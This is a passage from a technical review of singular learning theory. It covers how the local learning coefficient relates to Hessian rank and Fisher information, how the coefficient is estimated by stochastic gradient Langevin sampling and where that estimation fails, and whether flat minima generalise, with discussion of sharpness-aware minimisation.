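where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the right answer, the minimum is at w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is right, the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table is far more complicated than f₁ by any ordinary standard, but it has the lower LLC. A low LLC therefore means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent. Lau and colleagues suspect that in real neural networks it may also track simplicity in a broader sense, but they leave this as a conjecture.

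### Fisher information and rank

The Fisher information matrix F describes how a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weights. F is the average of the matrix ggᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of g, over inputs and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. If the weights move by a small δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is about ½δᵀFδ.

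In the two-weight network, treat squared error as the loss for Gaussian noise of unit variance. The output for an input of 1 is ab, its gradient is (b, a), and F is:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

This matrix equals the Hessian wherever ab = 1. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) explain in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the two matrices coincide at a global minimum if the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer and the network can match the true distribution exactly. Elsewhere they can differ.

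Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and F is invertible everywhere. In a regular model with N weights, λ = N/2 at every minimum, so λ depends only on the number of weights. Neural networks are singular (not regular), and the rank r of F (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) is generally below N.

The relation between λ and r depends on how the loss behaves along the directions in which F, or the Hessian at a minimum, has no curvature. If the weights can move along those directions without raising the loss, as along ab = 1, the directions contribute nothing to λ, and λ = r/2. If the loss rises, but only at fourth order or higher, λ can exceed r/2. Muta and Imaizumi proved that the Hessian's rank is at most 2λ at a minimum of an analytic population loss. They change coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of r squares plus a remainder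 in the other N − r coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the remainder cannot lower the total because it is never negative.

The remainder's contribution also has a ceiling. It has no second-order terms, and it cannot begin with third-order ones, which would make it negative on one side. It therefore grows no faster than the fourth power of distance, and each coordinate adds at most 1/4. Together, the two limits are

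r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (N − r)/4

Low curvature, low rank and low λ are different properties, as these losses in two weights show:

| Loss | Curvatures at (0, 0) | Rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01(u² + v²) | 0.02 and 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100(u + v)² | 400 and 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| u²v⁴ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, 0.01(u² + v²) is 20,000 times flatter than 100(u + v)², but its λ is twice as high. With three weights, one loss can have a lower Hessian rank than another and still have a higher λ. The loss u⁴ + v⁴ + s⁴ has rank 0 and a λ of 3/4, while u², which doesn't depend on the other two weights, has rank 1 and a λ of 1/2.

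Curvature and the LLC can also move in opposite directions during training. Hoogland and colleagues tracked both in a transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. From about step 20,000, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue fell while the estimated LLC was still rising.

### One function, several coefficients

Two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs if no smooth, invertible change of coordinates connects their weights. Muta and Imaizumi give an example with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and no activation function. The network has 26 weights. Its target needs only one hidden unit, so the other is spare. They compare three ways of making the spare unit harmless:

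| Spare unit | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sends output but reads no input | 14 | 7 |
| Reads input but sends no output | 21 | 10.5 |
| Does neither | 12 | 7 |

In the first case, changing any of the unit's 3 incoming weights affects the output, and in the second, changing any of its 10 outgoing weights does too. This accounts for most of the gap between 7 and 10.5. In the third case, the unit has no effect until both its incoming and outgoing weights move away from zero. The loss then rises at fourth order, which adds 1 to the LLC of 6 expected from the Hessian's rank. The LLC therefore depends on the particular weight setting as well as the function it computes.

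### Exact values from symmetry

The same mathematics gives exact values for part of an attention head. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that works on graphs. They trained only the query and key weights of one head to reproduce the attention of a teacher with known weights. If the incoming vectors have d entries and the queries and keys have k, the head has 2dk trainable weights. Its attention depends on these weights only through the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, so it is symmetric under invertible k × k matrices.

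When the teacher's product matrix has the full rank k, this symmetry provides k² flat directions, and λ = (2dk − k²)/2. When the rank r is lower, subtracting k² is wrong, because part of the symmetry leaves the unused weights where they are, at zero. Varadarajan and colleagues derive

λ = ½ × [r(2d − r) + (d − r)(k − r) − q]

where q is (k − r)²/4 rounded down. The multiplicity is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 if it is even. With d = 4 and k = 2, the head has 16 weights, and the formula gives:

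| Rank of the teacher's product | Half the Hessian's rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 |

For a teacher of rank 1, the Hessian shows curvature in seven directions. Of the other nine, three are flat and six raise the loss only at fourth order. Those six add 1.5 to λ.

Only continuous symmetries lower the LLC in this way. A finite symmetry, such as reversing the signs of both a and b in the two-weight network, maps a minimum to a separate, equivalent minimum and creates no flat direction. Varadarajan and colleagues make this point about graphs whose nodes can be swapped.

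Their low-rank result applies where the unused query and key weights are all zero, and they do not calculate the LLC at other weights that give the same product. They also assume that every change in the product matrix detectably changes the attention. Whether this holds depends on the data, so it needs checking in each case.

A trained head is unlikely to have a product of exactly reduced rank, and even a tiny departure from reduced rank changes λ. For the loss u⁴ + 0.000001u², λ is 1/2, the same as for u². But until ε falls to about 10⁻¹², the volume shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4), as it does for u⁴. A network can therefore be nearly degenerate at every tolerance that matters in practice and still have the same λ as a non-degenerate one.

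Exact values for whole networks are known mostly for simple architectures. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives formulas for linear networks of any depth. If every layer has 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no biases, and the target output is zero, a one-layer network has 100 weights and a coefficient of 50, a two-layer network has 200 weights and a coefficient of 37.5, and a three-layer network has 300 weights and a coefficient of 33.5. These coefficients are for the most degenerate minimum, and they fall as the number of weights rises. For networks with smooth non-linear activations, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds, which match the known exact values when the input is a single number.

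### Weights that are not at a minimum

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the population loss. Training lowers the training loss instead, and often stops before reaching a minimum of either. Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56, for example, ended at a saddle point.

Applying the definition anyway gives a meaningless answer. For the loss ½w² at w = 0.5, with a ball of radius 0.1, all the points between 0.4 and 0.5 have a lower loss than the centre, so they count as within tolerance however small ε is. As ε shrinks, the volume levels off at 0.1 instead of going to zero, so the exponent is 0. That would make the point as degenerate as possible, even though it is on a slope.

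Researchers nevertheless estimate LLCs throughout training, using noisy sampling with a penalty that keeps the samples close to the current weights. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates this way, but they call the reason for the stability an open problem. They suggest that a mid-training estimate might measure the LLC of a different surface, which nobody has yet identified, on which the current weights are at a critical point.

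Another way around the difficulty is to replace the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures a region's volume at a finite tolerance, and can use the KL divergence between predictions instead. The divergence from the trained network's own predictions is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so those weights are always at a minimum. The resulting volume measures how freely the weights can move without changing the predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

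### ReLU networks

The theory also assumes that the loss is analytic, which can fail for ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. Suppose a network outputs max(0, w) and the correct output is 0. At w = 0, every negative weight in the ball is also optimal, so V(ε) never falls below half the ball's volume, and λ = 0. An analytic loss can have λ = 0 only if it is constant around the minimum, but this loss rises when w is positive.

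Theoretical results exist for some ReLU networks. For those with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the inputs into regions where the same hidden units are active. The network is linear within each region, and the coefficient is a sum of values for linear networks. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) considers deep networks with more layers than the network that generated the data. It gives an upper bound on the corresponding coefficient in Bayesian learning. In one case, this bound is half the number of parameters in the data-generating network, no matter how many layers the larger network adds.

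Experiments are less encouraging. Muta and Imaizumi compared Hessian eigenvalues with estimated LLCs in small networks whose weights they had set so that the output was zero. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues was at most roughly twice the estimated LLC. With ReLU, the results did not clearly support this limit. One possible reason is that ReLU is not smooth, but sampling error in the LLC estimates could also have contributed.

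### Flat channels to infinity

Some apparent flat minima are actually long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly, as Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two hidden units become increasingly similar, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Together, they compute a small difference multiplied by a large number, such as 100 × (σ(z + 0.01) − σ(z)), where σ is the activation function. This approximates the slope of σ. In the limit, the pair acts as a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by that slope.

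If the outgoing weights have size A, the loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to 1/A². If the excess is exactly 1/A², then at A = 100 it is 0.0001, the slope along the channel is −0.000002, and the curvature is 0.00000006. Such a point is easy to mistake for a flat minimum. As A grows, the landscape flattens along the channel but sharpens across it, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows as A². Ordinary optimizers stop making progress once this eigenvalue reaches the limit set by their learning rate, which makes the stopping point look even more like a minimum.

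Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random starting weights on regression tasks. They found channels with every dataset, and more often when the target function was rough. Their solvers never stopped inside a channel. They infer that the minimum lies at infinity, which they confirm by calculation for a network with four weights. They expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet measured how common channels are there.

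A point in a channel has no LLC, because the loss is always lower a little further along. The near-zero curvature along the channel suggests that this direction adds almost nothing to λ, whereas substituting t = 1/A suggests that it adds 1/2, because the excess loss is then proportional to t², an ordinary quadratic minimum at t = 0. The invariance theorem does not apply to this substitution, because t = 0 corresponds to infinite weights. To detect a channel, Martinelli and colleagues check whether the weights have grown very large, whether two units have almost parallel incoming weights, and whether at least 90% of each update lies along the suspected channel.

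## How the local learning coefficient is estimated, and what can go wrong

For most networks nobody can calculate the LLC exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They let the weights wander at random near the trained network, with a pull towards low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The standard estimator comes from Lau and colleagues:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

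Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature, a positive number. A larger nβ makes the sampling favour low loss more strongly.

The formula follows from the definition of the LLC. Suppose weights are sampled with probability density proportional to exp(−nβ × loss), and the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is cε^λ. The volume per unit of loss at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the excess loss of a sample follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

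### The algorithm

The samples have to stay near the trained weights w*, or they would describe some other part of the landscape. Lau and colleagues add a pull towards w* with strength γ, which gives the localised posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim in choosing γ: the sampled region should cover the minimum but leave out its neighbours.

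Exact sampling from this distribution is too expensive for a large network. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with added noise:

new w = w − ½ε × [nβ × gradient + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The step size ε is also the variance of the Gaussian noise added to each weight. The whole procedure is short:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
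2. Draw a batch of examples, record its loss at the current weights and compute the gradient.
3. Take one SGLD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Discard the early readings, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing.
6. Average the remaining readings, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Each such run is called a chain. Running several chains from the same weights with different noise shows how much the estimate varies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives four to eight chains as typical.

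Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that the estimate at that temperature becomes unbiased as n grows. For a million examples, nβ is then about 72,000. The theorem assumes a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull doesn't impose a hard boundary. Lau and colleagues have conjectured but not proved that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ. Other researchers treat nβ as a setting to tune. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) sweeps the step size, nβ and γ over several checkpoints, and relies mainly on plots of the loss to judge whether the sampling has settled.

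### What a finite estimate counts

A single direction with curvature h shows what the settings do. The loss along it is ½hx², so the localised posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average loss is ½h/(nβh + γ), and the estimate is

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

The exact LLC of this direction is 1/2 for any positive curvature h. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, however, a direction with curvature 10 adds 1/4 to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.1 adds about 0.005. In general, directions with curvature far above γ/(nβ), which is 10 here, add nearly 1/2 each, and those far below it add almost nothing.

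The effect can be large, as networks A and B from the discussion of sharpness show. A has a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and is flat in the rest, so its LLC is 5, and these settings give an estimate of 4.95. B has a curvature of 0.1 in a million directions, so its LLC is 500,000, but the same settings give an estimate of 4,950. Lowering γ to 1 raises B's estimate to 375,000.

With these settings, the estimate also misses the higher-order growth that distinguishes the LLC from the Hessian. The loss u⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, but with γ = 300 the estimate is 0.001, because the pull keeps u within about 0.06 of zero, where u⁴ is tiny. Directions that are exactly flat, rise at fourth order or curve gently therefore all give much the same estimate.

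The estimate can also lose the LLC's invariance to rescaling. In the two-weight network, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the curvature is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the estimates are 0.08 and 0.45, respectively. With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, both are 0.50 because the threshold is far below either curvature.

A high nβ does not remove every error. The loss u²v² has an LLC of 1/2. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculated that even perfect sampling would give 0.43 at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, when centred slightly away from the crossing point. The error comes from the logarithm in the volume formula, whose effect shrinks very slowly as nβ grows.

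### Step size and chain length

SGLD takes finite steps, which spread the samples too widely. If a = nβh + γ is the total pull back towards the minimum in one direction, the finite steps multiply that direction's contribution by 1/(1 − εa/4). When εa is 2 the contribution doubles, and when εa reaches 4 the chain diverges. Cai tested the effect on a one-weight loss with an LLC of 1/2. The theory predicts 0.526 and 0.556 at two step sizes, and the measured averages were 0.528 and 0.555.

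Small steps cause the opposite error. A direction needs about 2/(εa) steps to settle, so in a short chain the flatter directions contribute too little. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. They suggest calculating how often an error-correcting version of the sampler would accept the steps, and aiming for an acceptance rate of 90 to 95%. They also advise lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

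The number of sampling steps can limit the sampled region much more than γ does. For networks with 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. In a flat direction, the noise moves a weight by only about 0.03 over that many steps, whereas γ = 1 alone would let it spread to about 1. Researchers therefore also have to report the number of steps and hold it fixed.

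### Checks against known answers

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no activation function, are the main test because Aoyagi's formula gives their coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated random such networks with up to 100 million weights and found that the estimates followed the formula closely. However, the formula gives the lowest LLC among the best solutions, and the solution they sampled around could have had a higher LLC.

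In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) closed the gap by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. Most of their tests used the most degenerate solutions, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They also tested more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation becomes infeasible for larger ones.

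All five samplers they compared had an average error near zero at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD achieved this, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. One of them, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. The other, AdamSGLD, also averages the gradients themselves over time.

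Another advantage of the RMSProp version is that its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, the recorded loss shows large spikes and the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the LLC's maximum possible value, which is half the number of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw a similar contrast when they estimated LLCs for individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return believable but wrong ones.

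The formula for a single direction may explain why. Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight, so the steepest directions reach the limit of εa = 4 long before the others. Just below that limit, a few directions count double or triple while the flatter ones, which have not settled, count too little, so the total can still look reasonable. Preconditioning brings the limits closer together, so many directions fail at once. This can't be the full explanation, because AdamSGLD also adapts its steps but deteriorates gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss readings.

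Ranking networks by LLC took less tuning than estimating their LLCs accurately. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the two adaptive samplers put networks in the right order at smaller step sizes than accurate estimates required. This is encouraging for researchers who care only about changes in the LLC. But the test was fairly easy because the networks in one size class differed greatly in width and depth, so many pairs must have had very different LLCs. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints can be much smaller.

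Some of the benchmark's results are also unexplained. At typical solutions, both adaptive samplers consistently overestimated the LLC, while plain SGLD was accurate. At the most degenerate solutions in networks of the same small size, plain SGLD underestimated it. No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers work on deep linear networks. The loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, and the usual convergence proofs assume gradients that grow far more slowly. Deep linear networks are also an unusually simple case, because their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In other networks it can be lower, as it is for the loss u⁴.

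### Negative estimates

An LLC estimate can be negative, although the true LLC cannot. This happens when the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the trained weights, usually because training stopped before reaching a local minimum.

If the loss near w* is linear with gradient length g, the samples drift downhill and the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and g = 1, that is −3. Adding this slope along Network A's flat directions would lower its estimate from 4.95 to 1.95. A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that the network is at a minimum, and a low estimate partway through training may be due to a slope rather than degeneracy.

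Downward curvature has a similar effect. At these settings, a curvature of −5 contributes −1/2 to the estimate. Below −10, the pull towards w* is too weak to keep the samples nearby, and they move away from it until the landscape changes shape. The most negative curvature that Böttcher and Wheeler measured in ResNet-56 was −16.4.

Lau and colleagues list smaller steps, shorter chains and a stronger pull toward the starting point as remedies. All three limit how far the samples explore, and a very strong pull makes the effect of the loss gradient negligible. A hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, instead restricted the samples to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the starting point. This removes the direct effect of the slope, but not the effect of downward curvature.

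*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimates the coefficient for a network of 20,601 weights trained to solve a heat equation. The estimate also depends on σ, the size of error that the statistical model allows, because the loss is divided by 2σ². With σ = 1, the estimates settled near 9.5 across different batch sizes, learning rates and starting weights. Reducing σ to 0.1 multiplies every curvature by 100, but it made the estimates only slightly larger. With σ = 0.01, they were often negative. Although the estimates were fairly stable between σ = 1 and σ = 0.1, they still count only the directions whose curvature is above a threshold. Barajas-Solano compares the network to a regular model with on the order of ten parameters, which assumes that the many directions below the threshold really are flat.

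### Noise in the loss readings

Each loss is measured on a batch of examples, so it contains random error, which the estimator multiplies by nβ. If nβ is 72,000, an error of 0.0001 in the loss of the trained weights shifts the estimate by about 7.

Cai studied a version that does not need this baseline. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², which also converges to the LLC under the theory's assumptions. At finite settings, the two versions give different values. When nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a curvature of 10 contributes 1/8 instead of 1/4, and the slope that gave −3 above gives +3. Batch noise also adds to the variance. In a one-weight test with an LLC of 1/2, loss readings with a standard error of only 0.00025 raised the estimate to 6.8.

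Cai corrects for noise by evaluating the same weights on many separate batches. The readings differ only because of noise, so their variance is the amount to subtract. In the one-weight test, this lowered the result to 0.58.

The correction changed the story told by real training runs. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and sampled around their checkpoints with nβ = 10,000. The averages were:

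| Epoch | Standard estimate | Standard formula, lowest sampled loss as baseline | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose. The standard estimate also rose, but using the lowest sampled loss as the baseline in the same formula made it fall.

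The corrected values are not LLCs either. When Cai varied the width of the sampled region eightfold, and so γ by a factor of 64, the corrected value at epoch 40 ranged from 65 to 840. The late rise still appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width, but it disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss variation that came from the slope. The rise is a repeatable feature of the measurement, but it may not reflect a change in degeneracy.

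### Settings that do not transfer

Lau and colleagues had to cut the step size 25-fold between their smallest and largest linear networks, and they advise tuning separately for each model size. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 across five experiments in a single project. Retuning is often necessary to keep the sampler stable, but changing nβ or γ moves the curvature threshold, and changing the step size or chain length affects how well the sampler settles along the flatter directions.

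Using the same settings doesn't make estimates from different networks comparable either. A pull of γ = 300 is tight for a layer with large weights and loose for one with small weights. The same problem arises within a network, for example between two attention heads whose weights differ in scale. In Cai's experiments, the width of the sampled region is in absolute units for the one- and two-weight tests but relative to the size of the weights for the MNIST networks, so a width of 1 means different things in the two cases.

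*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) does not use the sampler. A dead direction is one in which the Fisher information is zero at the trained weights. The method moves the weights a distance t along this direction and measures how quickly the Fisher information grows. If the loss grows as t^(2k), the Fisher information grows as t^(2(k−1)), and the direction's learning coefficient is 1/(2k). For example, if a network outputs u² when the right answer is 0, the Fisher information is 4u². It grows as the square of the distance, so k = 2 and the coefficient is 1/4, which is the value for a loss proportional to u⁴.

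Shirodkar tested the method in cases where theory predicts k. In linear networks with three, four and five layers, k should equal the number of layers, and the measurements were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In small vision transformers trained from scratch, the measured k for dead units was about 2 with GELU and 3 with squared ReLU, as predicted.

The method shows where the degeneracy is and what order it has, which can't be determined from a single sampled number. But it requires a cleanly formed dead direction and a way to find it in each type of layer. Some symmetries also look like k = 2 and can be distinguished only by their much smaller Fisher information. Calculating a total for the whole network requires knowing how the directions combine, because the coefficients of independent directions add up, while crossing directions contribute only the smallest coefficient among them. Nobody can yet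 list all the crossings in large networks, so Shirodkar still relies on the sampler for the total.

### Which comparisons hold up

Estimates are most defensibly compared between checkpoints of one network, using the same data, nβ, γ, step size, chain length and baseline. Comparing training runs of one architecture is also reasonable if all of these are the same. For their ResNet experiments, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each set of runs and used those settings for every checkpoint.

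Even with fixed settings, the estimate can change when degeneracy doesn't. The gradient usually shrinks during training, which can raise the estimate. The scale of the weights can also change. A network whose weights drifted from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) would appear more than five times as complex as before while computing the same function. Reporting the gradient length with each estimate and repeating the measurement at several values of γ would expose many such cases.

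Absolute LLC values are much less reliable, as are comparisons between architectures, between components of different sizes, or between papers that tuned their samplers separately. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler's settings on the same trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate across different step sizes. Two published LLCs can therefore differ solely because of their sampler settings.

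## Flatness and performance on new data

A network generalises if its loss on new data is close to its loss on the training data. Two arguments suggest that flat minima should generalise. One is based on the idea that the population loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss surface, and the other on the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

### Why flat minima might generalise

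The training loss and the population loss average over different examples, so their surfaces differ a little. Suppose the population surface is the training surface shifted sideways by a distance s. Training stops at the lowest point of the training surface, a distance s from the lowest point of the population surface. For a single weight with curvature h, the population loss there is ½hs² above its minimum. If s is 0.1, the excess is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

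In the standard statistical setting, steep surfaces shift less than flat ones, so this argument's assumption of equal shifts fails. Suppose the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer and the model can match the true distribution. The slope of the training loss at the best weight then has variance h/n, because the variance of one example's gradient is the Fisher information, which equals the curvature there. The shift is the slope divided by the curvature, so s² averages 1/(hn). The curvature therefore cancels in the expected excess loss, which is ½h × 1/(hn) = 1/(2n). With 100 examples, the typical shift is 0.1 for a curvature of 1 and 0.01 for a curvature of 100, but the expected excess loss is 0.005 in both cases.

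The description-length argument goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. If a rise of 0.005 in the loss is acceptable, a weight with curvature 1 can be off by 0.1, but a weight with curvature 100 can be off by only 0.01 and takes about 3.3 more bits to write down. Few short descriptions exist, so a network that has one is unlikely to fit many training examples by luck. But flatness alone doesn't guarantee a short description. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight. Rescaling the weights can change the number of bits too.

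Huang and Deng see PAC-Bayes bounds as a rigorous version of the argument. These bounds limit the expected test error of a network whose weights carry random noise. The bound depends on the noisy network's training error and on a penalty, the KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a distribution fixed before training. A flat minimum tolerates more noise, which lowers the penalty. For example, if the fixed distribution of one weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight is 1, the penalty is 4.6 when the weight carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 and 2.3 when the standard deviation is 0.1. But if the trained weight is 5, noise of 0.1 gives a penalty of 14.3, so a flat minimum far from the starting distribution can have a worse bound than a sharp one nearby. A quantity that appears in a valid bound can also be a bad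 predictor of generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, which typically correlates with generalisation in the opposite direction from what its bound suggests.

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) found that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data, and that the drop in performance correlated with sharpness. Jiang and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many small image classifiers with different training settings. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that the way Jiang's group summarised its results could hide settings in which a measure fails.

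### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Instead of the loss at w, SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of w:

the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

This is the loss at w plus the worst-case rise, so at a minimum the ideal objective penalises the largest Hessian eigenvalue, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, explain. Finding the true maximum at every step would be expensive, and SAM replaces it with a single step uphill:

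1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Climb to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
4. Go back to w and subtract η times the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradients per update instead of one. To first order, the second gradient is the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so SAM in effect penalises steep slopes. At a given distance from the floor of a valley, the slope is steeper where the valley is narrower, so the penalty pushes the weights towards the wider parts.

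The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² shows this push. At (3, 0.35), slightly off the valley floor, the ordinary gradient is (0.0175, 0.15). With ρ = 0.1, SAM climbs to (3.01, 0.45), where the gradient is (0.159, 1.06). Ordinary gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so it never moves along the valley. One SAM step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers a² − b² by about 0.002. SAM also lowers it from the other side of the valley, so over many steps it drifts towards the flattest solution, (1, 1).

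SAM often improves test accuracy, especially in image classification, and many researchers take this as evidence that flatness improves performance on new data. But in the two-weight example, every point on the valley floor computes the same function, so moving to a flatter point doesn't change performance on new data. When SAM improves accuracy, it must also be changing the function, and that change, rather than flatness, could be the cause.

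### The learning rate as a confound

Sharpness depends partly on how a network was trained. Each step of gradient descent on a parabola of curvature h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, so training is stable only if h is below 2/η.

Networks tend to train at this limit. When gradient descent uses the full training set, the largest Hessian eigenvalue usually rises during training, which researchers call progressive sharpening, and then hovers just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues (2021) named this regime the edge of stability.

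Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but Huang and Deng report that cubic terms in the loss pull the weights back. In the loss ½h(z)x², for example, x measures position across a valley and z measures position along it. If the curvature across the valley, h(z), exceeds 2/η, the weights bounce from side to side in growing jumps. The slope along the valley is ½h′(z)x², so bigger jumps push z harder towards lower curvature, until the bouncing dies down.

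Two networks can therefore differ in sharpness because they were trained with different learning rates. If the learning rate also affects test accuracy, sharpness and test accuracy will correlate even if neither influences the other. Batch size causes the same problem, because the noise of small batches usually keeps sharpness below the full-batch limit. Keskar's comparison varied the batch size, so it could not separate the effect of flatness from other effects of small batches.

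Kaur and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, raising the learning rate η lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and improved test accuracy, as the flat-minima argument predicts. With batches of 5,000, the largest eigenvalue still fell, staying close to 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. Some small-batch networks had much higher test accuracy than large-batch networks with similar largest eigenvalues.

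Several other changes to training also broke the link:

| Change | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raising learning rate and batch size in proportion | Fell | Stayed about the same |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | Fell | Rose |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | Fell | Fell slightly |
| Very high dropout (randomly switching off units) | Fell | Fell |
| Batch normalization (rescaling activity by batch statistics) | Mostly similar | Changed, for better or worse |

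The SAM rows are for networks without batch normalization. In networks with batch normalization, SAM improved test accuracy at both batch sizes. Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to the largest eigenvalue, since other measures, such as the trace, might behave differently.

Huang and Deng interpret the same dynamics as support for flat minima. The noise in stochastic gradient descent is strongest along steep directions, which helps the weights escape sharp minima. This explains why training tends to end in flat regions, but not why networks there should do well on new data. In Kaur's large-batch runs, extra flatness brought no benefit.

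### Sharpness across modern networks

The largest eigenvalue may be a bad measure, since rescaling can change it at will. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the sharper network in each pair always has the higher test error, and −1 if it always has the lower. At 0.30, the flatter network has the lower test error in about 65% of pairs.

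| Networks | Correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on shifted images |
| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | At most 0.04 |
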